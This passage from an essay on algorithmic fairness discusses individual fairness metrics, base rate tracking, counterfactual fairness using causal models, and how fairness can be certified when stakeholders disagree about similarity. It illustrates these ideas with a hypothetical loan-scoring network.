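If the metric instead counts each year of age as 0.1, one day counts as about 0.0003, and the chance can rise by only that much per day. The state would have to run a lottery in which the chance rose from zero to certainty over ten years. Legislators could avoid this by placing everyone below the driving age at distance 1 from everyone above it. But then they would have copied the law into the metric, and they could no longer use the condition to judge whether the law was fair. Johnson and Jordan also considered weaker versions of the maxim that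 don't use a metric, but Fleisher reports that they found the plausible ones too weak to help promote justice.

People disagree about how much unfairness a cutoff involves. Berg, in *Bright Lines in Juvenile Justice*, discusses US Supreme Court decisions that limit juvenile punishment using age as an imperfect proxy for culpability. These rules guarantee that outcomes won't be ideal, because some juveniles get less punishment than they deserve. Borden, in *Quantitative Model for Measuring Line-Drawing Inequity*, argues that legal lines, such as speed limits, cause inequity because they treat similarly situated people differently. On this view, a violation at a cutoff reveals a real inequity, but the benefits of a clear rule might still outweigh it.

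The driving age may not even have this drawback. *Age, Time, and Discrimination* argues that equality often fails to explain what is wrong with age discrimination, because it depends on comparing one person with another. Two people born a day apart have different rights on one day, but over their whole lives they wait equally long to drive. A specification that compares applicants as they are on a single day leaves this out.

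These cases matter because defenders of individual fairness often fall back on the claim that similar treatment is necessary for fairness, even if it isn't sufficient. A fair law that violates the condition would refute that claim too, and differences in what people want may also refute it. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) studies fairness when people prefer different outcomes. If two similar employees want different shifts and each gets the one they asked for, their treatment differs but neither has been wronged.

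### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

Fleisher recommends using individual fairness together with group checks, and Binns argues that the two don't express opposing principles. He thinks either measure can serve consistency or egalitarianism, even though individual fairness seems to express the first and group fairness the second. Luck egalitarians, for example, hold that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose. A university could build this into a similarity metric by treating an applicant who took an exam in a second language as similar to a native speaker with a higher mark.

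The bank could do the same with tenure. Suppose it concludes that discrimination by landlords has reduced the tenure of everyone in one group by 0.2, and that the groups are otherwise alike. It adds 0.2 to each member's tenure when measuring distance, but does not change the network. A member with an income of 0.5 and a tenure of 0.5 now counts as similar to a non-member with an income of 0.6 and a tenure of 0.8. They score 0.30 and 0.48, so the gap of 0.18 exceeds the tolerance of 0.15 and the network fails. A group check also detects this fault. As long as nobody's score is zero, the group's average score is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 lower than it would be without the discrimination.

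If the bank had concluded that people freely chose the shorter tenures, it would have had no reason to adjust the metric or expect equal averages. Binns argues that much of the apparent conflict between the measures comes from unstated disagreements like this one about what caused a difference. But particular measures can still conflict. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) measures individual and group unfairness with inequality indices and finds trade-offs between them.

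Binns also questions how far individual fairness treats people as individuals. Aristotle also thought that general rules can't capture everything about human behaviour, and some legal thinkers conclude that each person deserves a judgment on their own circumstances. The loan network gives 0.3 to every applicant with 0.5 on both features, whatever their other circumstances, and a certificate would not change this. In Binns's view, individual fairness is group fairness for very small groups, each made up of people who share a set of features.

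Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, give a different account of what makes a fairness notion individual. They argue that any fairness notion should rest on comparisons, and that there should be finite evidence whenever a classifier violates an individual notion. The ε-δ rule meets both requirements, since a counterexample consists of two people and their scores. They also want unfairness to have a direction, for example from an ordering of the possible decisions. The ε-δ rule lacks a direction because it limits the gap between two scores without identifying which person has grounds to complain. If the bank specified that higher scores are better, the lower-scoring applicant could use the counterexample to seek a remedy.

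The demand for comparisons also helps explain why individual fairness can't detect Universal Rejection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists comparative versus non-comparative justice as a standard contrast in the theory of justice. A qualified student rejected along with everyone else can't point to a similar person who did better. The student's complaint is non-comparative because it concerns what the college owes any qualified applicant.

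### Replacing people with groups

Eva would give up the Lipschitz condition and compare groups instead. He argues that there is no principled way to find the metric. Suppose the bank uses a second program to pick the features that best predict repayment and builds the metric from them. The second program is also a predictive algorithm, and it might be unfair. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on without end. If the bank checks it another way, or not at all, the Lipschitz condition isn't a requirement on every predictive algorithm. Several programs may also predict repayment equally well from different features, so accuracy can't determine which metric to use.

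Dwork and colleagues suggested that people might have a say in how the metric compares them with others. Eva replies that a member of a minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that does not account for racial bias. The program would then count as fair to that person even if racial bias had lowered their score.

His alternative is base rate tracking. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property that the program predicts, such as repaying a loan. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 80% of one group and 70% of another repay, their average scores should differ by 0.10. A larger difference violates a version of the Lipschitz condition that compares groups instead of people. A smaller difference also violates base rate tracking, although the Lipschitz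 condition doesn't limit how similarly different people can be treated. Base rate tracking would therefore rule out a program that gave everyone a score of zero, unless the groups' base rates were equal.

Base rate tracking compares group averages, which can hide what happens to individuals. If a bank swaps the scores of a strong applicant and a weak one from the same group, the group's average stays the same. The Lipschitz condition can detect the swap if the metric counts either applicant as similar to someone whose score didn't change. Eva acknowledges this but calls it a Pyrrhic victory, because it depends on having a metric. He suggests adding other group criteria, such as equal rates of false positives and false negatives, which would reveal many such swaps. But he also cites a proof that, outside trivial settings, no program can satisfy base rate tracking and have both of those rates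 equal across groups. The criteria therefore can't all be necessary for fairness, though violating any one of them could still be a sign of unfairness.

Base rates can themselves reflect injustice. In Fleisher's first admissions program, racism lowers the success rate of Black students, so base rate tracking would require the program to give them lower scores on average. Eva sets aside the dispute over base rates that result from discrimination, but notes that a university could use accurate predictions and still give disadvantaged applicants preference in its decisions. That may be the right policy, but someone would then have to decide how much preference to give, which is the kind of moral judgment that base rate tracking was supposed to avoid.

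### A definition or a test?

The Lipschitz condition fails as a definition of fairness. Universal Rejection satisfies it under every metric, and the two admissions programs show that people have to know what is fair before they can choose a metric. These objections apply equally to the ε-δ rule.

A test can be useful without defining fairness, as long as a violation gives someone a good reason to investigate. The need for prior moral judgments is a much smaller problem for this use, because an auditor can state them openly and check whether the network follows them. Fleisher accepts this use, treating a clear violation as evidence of unfairness and a pass as evidence of fairness that other findings, such as an unexpected gap between groups, can override.

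The other two objections do limit the test. Where a decision involves incommensurable values, as in admissions, an auditor who uses the Lipschitz condition relies on exact distances that nobody can fully justify. The ε-δ rule with a separate threshold for each feature is easier to defend, although people can still dispute the thresholds. If a decision has a cutoff, the test may flag pairs whose different treatment is justified, so someone has to examine the reasons for the cutoff before calling the system unfair.

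## Does replacing the metric with a causal model remove the problem?

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an applicant's score is fair if they would have received the same score had they belonged to a different group. This definition doesn't need a metric of how similar two applicants are. But nobody can observe the life an applicant would have had in another group, so the bank has to compute it from a structural causal model, a set of equations stating which variables cause which.

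"Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example of why a causal model might help. An insurer predicts accidents from the colour of people's cars. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than others. An insurer that looked only at colour would overcharge them, even though it never used their race. With a causal model, the insurer can estimate each driver's aggressiveness and base the price on that. In a simple linear version, it can do this by adding race as an input to the prediction.

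### Infer, change, recompute

Suppose the members of one group have shorter tenures than the bank's other applicants, and an analyst at the bank explains this with the equation

T = 0.5(1 − A) + U.

T is tenure, and A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. U is a background variable between 0 and 0.5 that covers everything else affecting how long someone stays at one address. Members' tenures therefore run from 0 to 0.5 and other people's from 0.5 to 1. The analyst assumes that group membership does not affect income.

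The loan network gives a member with an income of 0.6 and a tenure of 0.3 a score of 0.36 + 0.12 − 0.2 = 0.28. To test the score, the analyst infers the member's background variable, U = 0.3, then changes A from 1 to 0 while keeping U the same, and recomputes everything that depends on A. Tenure becomes 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the score becomes 0.36 + 0.32 − 0.2 = 0.48.

The score changes by 0.20 for anyone with an income of at least a third. Kusner and colleagues allow no change in the prediction, but the network would fail even with the bank's tolerance of 0.15.

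Often the data don't determine a person's background variables exactly, so the general definition compares probabilities:

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Ŷ is the prediction, X stands for the person's other features, and A←a′ means the analyst has set the protected attribute to a′. Both sides start from the same features x and actual group a because they concern the same person.

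Some verification tools use the name "counterfactual fairness" for a much simpler test. VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)* describes a tool that flips the sensitive attribute in the network's input, keeps every other feature fixed and checks whether the predicted class changes. The check takes less than a second per person. But the loan network has no input for group membership, so every applicant to the bank would pass, and the test can't detect discrimination that reaches the score through tenure.

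A verifier could also check the causal version. The analyst's equation matches each member with a non-member who has the same income and a tenure 0.5 longer, and the verifier can use the product network to search all such pairs for the largest score gap, which is 0.20. In effect, the equation defines a similarity metric in which the two people in each pair are at distance zero. Kusner and colleagues note a similar connection between their definition and individual fairness. The bank therefore still has to decide who counts as similar to whom, now by choosing an equation.

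### Two models that fit the same data

A second analyst thinks that belonging to the group doesn't affect tenure at all. In this analyst's model, a variable N that the bank doesn't record determines both:

A = N and T = 0.5(1 − N) + U.

N might be 1 for people whose families immigrated recently. Recent immigration is why they belong to the group and also why their tenures are short, since they haven't had time to stay anywhere for long. The second analyst sets A to 0, which replaces the equation for A but leaves N at 1, so the applicant's tenure stays at 0.3 and the score doesn't change.

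A always equals N, so both models give members a tenure of U and everyone else a tenure of 0.5 + U. If the analysts agree on how many applicants are members and how U and income vary, any set of records of group, income, tenure and score is equally likely under both models, so more loan applications would not help the bank choose between them. The table shows the verdicts for the applicant with an income of 0.6 and a tenure of 0.3.

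| Test | Tenure after the change | New score | Change in score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the attribute only | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0 | pass |
| First model, change A | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.20 | fail |
| Second model, change A | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0 | pass |
| Second model, change N | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.20 | fail |

The last row follows a recommendation by Kusner and colleagues that anyone who protects an attribute should normally protect its causes too. For example, anyone who protects race should also protect the mother's race. If the bank protects N, the network fails under both models. But a lender might argue that someone who arrived two years ago can't have spent ten years at one address, and that this is a legitimate reason for a lower score. Whether recent immigration deserves protection is a moral and legal question that the equations don't settle.

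The wording of the question can also lead to the last row. People sometimes answer "what if she had not belonged to the group?" by changing the earlier facts that would have had to be different, which philosophers call a backtracking counterfactual. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) discusses a similar reading, in which imagining that someone had a different age also means adjusting their income. In the second model, the bank's applicant would have been a non-member only if N had been 0, and her tenure would then have been 0.8.

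If researchers could randomly assign people to groups and observe their tenures, they could tell which of the two models was right. Some questions about individuals would still remain open. Kusner and colleagues warn that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results.

For example, suppose U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.5. A third analyst keeps the first model for non-members but gives members a tenure of 0.5 − U instead of U. Members' tenures are still spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so the experiment would give the same results under either model. In the first model, a member with an income of 0.6 and a tenure of 0.4 would have had a tenure of 0.9 outside the group, and her score changes by 0.20. In the third model, her U is 0.1, so her tenure would have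 been 0.6 and her score changes by 0.08, which is within the tolerance. For a member with a tenure of 0.1, the change is 0.20 in the first model and 0.32 in the third. The average harm is the same in both models, but in the third it is greater for members with shorter tenures.

### Hidden causes in real data

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, without letting race or sex affect the prediction. They thought race and sex had influenced both measures, so they could not use either directly. One of their models assumes that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, affects all the grades. Another splits each measure into a part that race and sex explain and a remainder, and predicts from the remainders.

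The typical error was 0.929 with the knowledge model, 0.918 with the remainders, and 0.873 for a predictor that used everything, including race and sex. Kusner and colleagues explain that the remainders model is more accurate than the knowledge model because it makes stronger assumptions. A school could not treat the smaller error as evidence that those assumptions were true, because the error is measured on real students, while the assumptions concern what would have happened to those students if their race had been different.

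They also tested whether the ordinary predictors were counterfactually fair, assuming the knowledge model was correct. Changing a student's race changed the predictions, while changing sex made little difference because the fitted links between sex and the two measures were weak. These results depend on the knowledge model being accurate.

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) measured how much harm could result from unmeasured confounding, the mistake of leaving out of the model something that affects two of its variables. In their law school model, race affects college grades and LSAT scores, and college grades also affect LSAT scores. The model assumes that any other influences on grades are unrelated to any other influences on LSAT scores. A good high school could break this assumption by raising both.

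They represent such hidden causes by a correlation between the unexplained parts of the two measures. They assume the data can't reveal the size of this correlation, so they set a limit on it and look for the worst violation of fairness within that limit. They first train a predictor that is counterfactually fair if the correlation is zero. They then suppose the correlation has some other value, refit the equations and use them to generate a counterfactual version of each student. The predictor gives the real student and the counterfactual one different results, and the average squared difference measures the unfairness. A domain expert has to judge how strong a correlation is plausible. Statisticians used similar reasoning in the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

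For the law students, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, then grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9 and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the early jump comes from a small error elsewhere in the model and the late rise from numerical problems. If so, those parts of the curve have little to do with hidden causes. A second experiment used a survey of UK National Health Service staff to predict their health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation. The pattern was similar when hidden causes linked all three measures.

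In both experiments the fair predictor had lower unfairness than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that ignored it. But the comparison is uneven because the researchers used different measures. They measured the fair predictor's unfairness by how much its prediction changed between the real and the counterfactual person, and the ordinary predictors' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's on the real data. Any disagreement with the fair predictor therefore counted as unfairness, even if it had nothing to do with race.

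The method would help the bank if income and tenure shared a hidden cause. But it would not reveal the dispute between the two analysts, because it covers only hidden causes shared by features, while N links a feature to the protected attribute.

### Satisfying several models at once

If the analysts can't agree, the bank could look for a score that both would accept. Suppose it adds 0.5 to every member's tenure before scoring. The applicant with an income of 0.6 and a tenure of 0.3 now gets 0.48. In the first model, she would have had a tenure of 0.8 as a non-member and received the same score, so the correction makes the network fair. But in the second model, she would have kept her tenure of 0.3 and lost the adjustment, and her score would have been 0.28, so the correction makes the network fail.

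To be exactly fair in both models, the score would have to ignore group membership and stay the same when tenure increases by 0.5. No score that rewards longer tenure can do this, so the bank would have to stop using tenure. An analyst with a similar theory about income could force the bank to drop income too. Russell, Kusner and colleagues point out in *When Worlds Collide* (2017) that each additional model adds constraints, and that in the limit only a classifier that treats everyone identically is fair in all of them.

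They therefore allow the prediction to change by up to a tolerance in each model. The bank's tolerance is 0.15, and it can compromise between the models by adding 0.25 to members' tenures. The applicant then scores 0.38. Her score would have been 0.48 in the first model and 0.28 in the second. Both changes are 0.10, so the adjusted network passes.

Averaging over the models would be easier, but it can hide a violation. If the bank considered the two models equally likely, the original network would have an expected change of 0.10 for this applicant and would pass, even though the change is 0.20 if the first model is right. Russell and colleagues reject a similar shortcut, averaging the classifiers that are fair in each model, because the averaged classifier could be quite unfair in some or all of the models. They add that a regulator might want a limit on the worst case.

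Their own method trains a classifier with a penalty for exceeding the tolerance in any of the models. They tested it on the law school data with two causal models, and on the COMPAS data with two models that differed in which causal links they included. Accuracy improved as they loosened the tolerance. On COMPAS, even when they required a high probability of staying within the tolerance, the classifiers were much more accurate than one that gave everyone the same prediction. However, they required the condition to hold for only 95% of the people in the data, which is much weaker than a certificate.

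A reviewer for NIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models and asked how anyone would obtain one. If the bank left the first analyst's model off its list, the original network would pass.

### Can race or sex be a variable?

All of these methods change the value of a variable for race or sex and keep the rest of the person's background. Some critics doubt that race and sex can be varied in this way. Issa Kohler-Hausmann published an early version of this objection in 2018. According to a summary by Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, she argued that the counterfactual causal model is the wrong tool for detecting discrimination in both law and social science.

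*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the objection using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because more women applied to departments that were harder to get into, and it vanished within departments. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, draws a direct arrow from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. He treats the direct arrow as intentional discrimination.

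Separating the two paths requires assuming modularity, which means that one causal link can be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex. In their view, the higher number of men applying to study maths and the association of maths with men are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, rather than separate effects of sex. They compare this to Catholicism, which consists partly of practices like Sunday Mass. If all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, the religion would have changed, and nobody could assume that its other effects would stay the same.

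They also connect the objection to why sex discrimination is wrong. Someone who rejected applicants with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong, because society already treats men and women differently in many other ways. If a causal model removes these patterns and keeps only "sex on its own", it also removes the reason to worry about sex discrimination. In the bank's case, if landlords' distrust is part of what it means to belong to the group, short tenure isn't simply an effect of membership.

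Pearl replied to earlier critics of modularity that a change can make sense in theory even if nobody has a tool for carrying it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the difficulty isn't practical. They think that social categories become something else when their parts change, just as taking a hydrogen atom away from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, with different properties.

Kusner and colleagues consider it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex can't be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They also point to experiments that change the race employers perceive by randomising the names on job applications.

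Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people don't agree on what race is or how others perceive it, so a modeller must first specify both. They review three views: that races are biological kinds, that races don't exist, and that society created them. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may fit only the first, which they consider scientifically outdated. This conclusion is hasty, because citizenship is entirely a social creation and a bank can still sensibly ask what score an applicant would have received as a citizen. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe the test as changing race while keeping everything else about the person the same. That describes the flip in FairNNV better than the definition by Kusner and colleagues, which also changes whatever race affects.

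The argument from modularity is stronger, but it applies more to some uses of causal models than to others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can imagine a single Catholic who never goes to Mass, since this leaves the religion as it is. They are concerned with changing the category across society. Counterfactual fairness considers a change to one applicant in a society that otherwise stays the same, so the group keeps its meaning and the landlords keep their prejudices. The objection has more force against an analyst who holds tenure fixed, finds no direct effect of group membership and concludes that the bank does not discriminate.

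Even for a single applicant, someone has to decide what would have stayed the same if she had been born outside the group. She might have had different parents, schools and work, and the analyst assumes in choosing U that some of this would not have changed. Kasirzadeh and Smart observe that all counterfactuals depend on which imagined worlds count as most similar to the real one. Pearl suggests that people can agree on this because they share a mental model of how the world works, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people in different social positions form different models. If they are right, the bank would face the same disagreement about similarity, now over possible lives instead of pairs of applicants.

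The two sides agree that modellers should state their assumptions. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) presents this as a main advantage of causal models, which make explicit what intuitive ideas of fairness take for granted. Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten kinds of assumption for developers to state, including which account of race they use and whom they consulted about it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would add diagrams of what makes up a social category, so that people can debate which ways of acting on that category are wrong.

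### Which causal paths are unfair?

Evidence from outside the bank's files could settle part of the analysts' dispute. Researchers could send landlords matching enquiries under different names, as in the job application experiments. Fewer replies to names typical of the group would support the first model. Housing records might show whether members' tenures grew longer after a ban on such discrimination. Kusner and colleagues regard causal models as provisional and expect people to revise them when someone measures a hidden variable. But measuring N would help the bank only if N and group membership differed for some people, which the second model rules out.

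But the bank and its critics could agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts. Suppose research shows that landlords' discrimination accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 difference in tenure, and the other 0.2 arises because members of the group move more often for seasonal work. If both paths are unfair, changing an applicant's group moves the score by 0.20 and the network fails. If only the landlords' path is unfair, the score moves by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the network passes. Housing experiments can't determine whether the bank may hold seasonal work against applicants, and someone might also ask why members of this group do so much of it.

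Kusner and colleagues mention versions of their definition that apply only to some causal paths. Russell and colleagues give an example in which a university predicts which students will graduate on time. Students of some races more often need a job, which leaves them less time to study. A strict meritocrat might say that the university should take each student's actual study hours as given, and so leave out the link from race to study hours when it recomputes the prediction. Someone who thought the lost hours were an injustice would keep that link.

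Another approach begins by describing a fairer world. Kusner and colleagues train their predictor on real-world data and use an imagined world for comparison. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) proposes training and testing the model and making predictions in a fictitious "warped" world. It treats counterfactual fairness as necessary but not sufficient, because predictions should also be well calibrated for individuals.

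*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a "fictitious and normatively desired" (FiND) world. Predictions in that world satisfy counterfactual fairness, but the paper notes that this doesn't necessarily ensure fairness between groups. For example, the loan network passes the test under the second model, but members still score 0.20 lower on average when the two groups have the same incomes and no income is below a third.

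To use this approach, the bank would have to decide which world is desirable. In a world without discrimination by landlords, members' tenures would be 0.3 longer. In a world where members also needed seasonal work no more than anyone else, their tenures would be 0.5 longer.

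## What can be proved when people disagree about similarity?

Suppose an equal-pay group joins the dispute over the loan network. The housing charity wants the bank to count only income, because landlords' prejudice shortened some people's tenures. The equal-pay group replies that employers' prejudice lowered some people's incomes, so the bank should count only tenure. The bank still wants to count both. People asked to judge similarity often disagree, so another round of interviews may not produce one metric. The bank could instead look for a proof that holds despite the disagreement.

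### Satisfying every party

The most demanding certificate requires the network to pass under every metric that some party defends. The Lipschitz condition then limits the gap between two applicants' scores to m(x, y), the smallest distance that any party assigns to them.

The real limit can be lower still, because it also depends on other applicants. For any third applicant z,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |f(x) − f(z)| + |f(z) − f(y)| ≤ m(x, z) + m(z, y).

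The same holds for longer chains, so the limit on the difference between two applicants' scores is the length of the shortest path between them, where the length of each step is the smallest distance any party gives it. No stricter limit follows, because if the bank picked one applicant and scored everyone by the length of their shortest path from that person, capped at 1, the scores would satisfy every party.

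Under the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Taking the smallest distance that several metrics assign to each pair of people often breaks this inequality, even if each metric obeys it. The bank can still use the original framework, since Dwork and colleagues note that it requires only a symmetric, non-negative function that gives each person distance zero from themselves.

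Because of these detours, the bank can satisfy both parties only with a network that gives everyone the same score. Take one applicant with 0.9 on both features and another with 0.1 on both. The charity and the equal-pay group both put them 0.8 apart, so either would accept a large difference in their scores. But a third applicant could have an income of 0.9 and a tenure of 0.1. The charity puts this person at distance zero from the first applicant, and the equal-pay group puts them at distance zero from the second, so all three must get the same score. The same argument applies to any two applicants, because a third applicant can always match one on income and the other on tenure.

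The collapse is less severe if each party gives the other's feature some weight. Suppose the charity adds the income difference to 0.2 times the tenure difference, and the equal-pay group does the reverse. The shortest path changes each feature using the lower of its two weights, so the limit on the score difference is 0.2 times the sum of the income and tenure differences. The same two applicants are 0.96 apart for both parties, but their scores can differ by at most 0.32.

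The ε-δ rule is looser. In the original dispute, each step through the go-between may change the score by at most δ, so no two scores may differ by more than 2δ, or 0.30. The loan network's scores run from 0 to 0.8, so it fails. Its worst gap is 0.46 under the charity's metric and 0.64 under the equal-pay group's.

But Shah found that shrinking the scores can produce a pass without changing any decision. If the bank multiplied every score and its cutoff by 0.23, the worst gaps would fall to about 0.11 and 0.15, both within the tolerance, and the same people would still get loans. Such a certificate therefore means little unless the parties fix the scale of the scores or choose δ with that scale in mind.

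Unanimity works better when one party is always stricter than another. The charity's distances are never larger than the bank's, so a network that passes under the charity's metric also passes under the bank's. If those were the only two parties, the bank could satisfy both by cutting the weight on tenure to 0.09. It would then lose most of the information in tenure, and the charity's metric alone would set the standard.

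Dwork and colleagues also consider letting people choose, from a menu of metrics, how a service compares them with others, but leave open whether using different metrics for different people makes sense. If applicants could choose either the charity's metric or the equal-pay group's, whatever their features, and the bank had to honour every choice, the scores would collapse in the same way.

### Letting a majority decide

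*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) studies panels whose members may disagree. A member objects to a pair of people if the gap between their scores exceeds the distance that member assigns them by more than a set allowance. The panel reports a violation if at least a fraction γ of its members object. A very low γ gives each member a veto, which is the unanimity standard, while a γ of 1 requires every member to object.

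They prove that the panel behaves like a single member on any one pair, though that member may differ from pair to pair. When the m members are ordered by the distance they give the pair, from smallest to largest, the member in position γm, rounded up, decides, because everyone earlier in the order objects whenever that member does.

The bank could turn this into a certificate by checking every pair of applicants that at least two of its three parties call similar. Two parties both call a pair similar only if income and tenure each differ by at most 0.1, which is the bank's own definition. The original network therefore passes, with a worst gap of 0.10.

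Yet two of the three parties think this network is unfair. The charity objects to pairs with similar incomes but very different tenures, and the equal-pay group objects to pairs with similar tenures but very different incomes. On each of these pairs, the other two parties outvote the objector, but if all three voted on the whole network, they would reject it by two to one. A certificate of majority support should therefore specify whether the parties voted on pairs or on the whole network.

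Majority voting doesn't always prevent the collapse either. Suppose the bank adds debt as a third feature, and each of three parties counts a different feature and ignores the other two. If two applicants differ only in debt, two of the three parties put them at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition requires equal scores. The same is true of applicants who differ only in income or only in tenure. Changing one feature at a time turns any applicant into any other, so everyone must again get the same score.

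### Reporting results for every tolerance

The bank could also publish the worst score gap for a range of tolerances and let readers apply their own standards. Benussi and colleagues say that the ε-δ rule makes this kind of analysis necessary, and they plot the certified bound as a curve over ε. For the loan network, the worst gaps are:

| ε | Bank's metric | Income only | Tenure only |
|---|---|---|---|
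| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Every entry in the table is a theorem, and publishing the entries does not reduce accuracy because the network stays the same. In this table, the choice of metric matters more than the tolerance ε. Raising ε from 0 to 0.2 adds at most 0.20 to any column, while changing the metric at ε = 0.1 adds at least 0.36. The parties should therefore spend more time on which features count than on the exact tolerance.

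On a larger network, each table entry needs a separate verifier run, and a run that stops early gives only an upper bound. Even with the table, someone else still has to make the decision. The charity can see that it has a complaint, but the bank has made no promise about it.

*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses curves in a similar way when people disagree about which kind of fairness matters. It plots individual fairness against group fairness on four datasets as the weights on the two change, so that people with competing goals can look for an acceptable compromise.

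### Weighting the metrics

Someone who is unsure which party is right might average the metrics, weighting each by how confident they are that it is correct. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, suggest this type of combination for loans. One metric would compare credit scores, and the other would aim to increase lending to historically underrepresented groups, for example by treating the top applicants in each group alike. The weights would determine how much the combined metric favoured accuracy or correcting underrepresentation.

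If the bank gives the charity's metric a credence of w and the equal-pay group's 1 − w, the distance between two applicants is

w·(difference in income) + (1 − w)·(difference in tenure).

The loan network's score can change by 0.6 times the income difference plus 0.4 times the tenure difference, so it meets the Lipschitz condition only if w is exactly 0.6. Under the ε-δ rule with the bank's tolerances, it passes for any w between 0.40 and about 0.73. A bank that chose its credences after training the network could still choose ones that pass.

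Averaging also rewards exaggeration. When the parties' metrics are weighted equally, the network fails the Lipschitz condition because its weight on income is 0.6 and the averaged metric allows only 0.5. If the charity doubled all its distances, the limit would rise to 1 and the network would pass. Under a majority rule, a party gains nothing by raising its distance for a pair if that distance is already above the deciding one.

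Using the averaged metric can exclude a complaint that one party considers decisive. Suppose two applicants have the same tenure, but one has an income of 1 and the other 0.5, and their scores are 0.30 apart. The equal-pay group puts them at distance zero. Under the averaged metric with equal weights, they are 0.25 apart, which is too far to count as similar, so the certificate doesn't cover them.

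The parties could instead rank their demands. *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how stakeholders assess AI fairness, lists ranking criteria as an option, along with weighting them and requiring all of them to hold. The study concerns different kinds of fairness criteria, but most participants chose different criteria for different features, so a single weight for each party might not capture what people want.

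### Protecting groups on average

All these methods assume that each party can state a complete metric. Kim and colleagues require much less. They ask for the distances of a random sample of pairs, and they guarantee fairness on average within chosen sets of pairs. One set might pair applicants from two neighbourhoods who have low debts. For every set S in the collection, their rule, metric multifairness, is

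average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where τ is a small allowance.

The sets can overlap, and there can be very many of them. The number of distances needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million only doubles it. Halving τ roughly quadruples the number of distances, and protecting sets a tenth as common takes about ten times as many. Kim and colleagues also prove that the logarithm is unavoidable. With substantially fewer random distances, a method's predictions can be barely better than with none.

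Broad groups are not enough. If one population has better credit on average than another, the average distance between their members is large. A lender could then treat everyone in the first population better than everyone in the second, including the second population's qualified members. A richer collection would include a set that pairs the qualified members of both populations. If the average distance in that set is 0.01 and τ is also 0.01, then the score gap exceeds the distance by at most 0.10 for at least 80% of the pairs.

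The remaining pairs have no such protection. Suppose a set has 100 pairs, an average distance of 0.05 and a τ of 0.05. Twelve of its pairs could have score gaps of 0.8, the largest the loan network can produce, if the other 88 had no gap. Groups that are too small, or that nobody thought to include, are also unprotected.

With high probability, Kim and colleagues' method learns a predictor that meets the rule and is nearly as accurate as the best rule-abiding predictor of its type. They describe their results as theoretical, so the loss of accuracy on real loans is unknown. The method also assumes one underlying metric, although the answers can be noisy as long as they are right on average. If the bank asked a randomly chosen member of a divided panel about each pair, the answers would average to the panel's mean distance, and the bank would be enforcing a metric that weights every member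 equally, perhaps without realising it.

### Uncertainty about who will apply

Wicker and colleagues address a different uncertainty with their distributional certificates, namely which population a network will be used on. Their bound on the average worst-case gap also covers populations within γ of the data, which helps a bank that trains a network in one region and uses it in another. In one experiment, they trained networks on Californian census data and estimated γ from the differences between states. The largest value was 0.15 for predicting employment and 0.4 for predicting health insurance.

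In the table, networks trained to minimise the certified bound are less accurate than networks trained without the sensitive feature. A bound of 1 means that there is no guarantee.

| Prediction | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified training | Bound, ordinary | Bound, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 82.0% | 72.5% | 1.000 | 0.042 |
| Employment | 80.9% | 72.4% | 0.999 | 0.067 |
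| Health insurance | 72.1% | 68.1% | 1.000 | 0.071 |

A milder version of the training kept accuracy on income at 76.3%, with a bound of 0.095.

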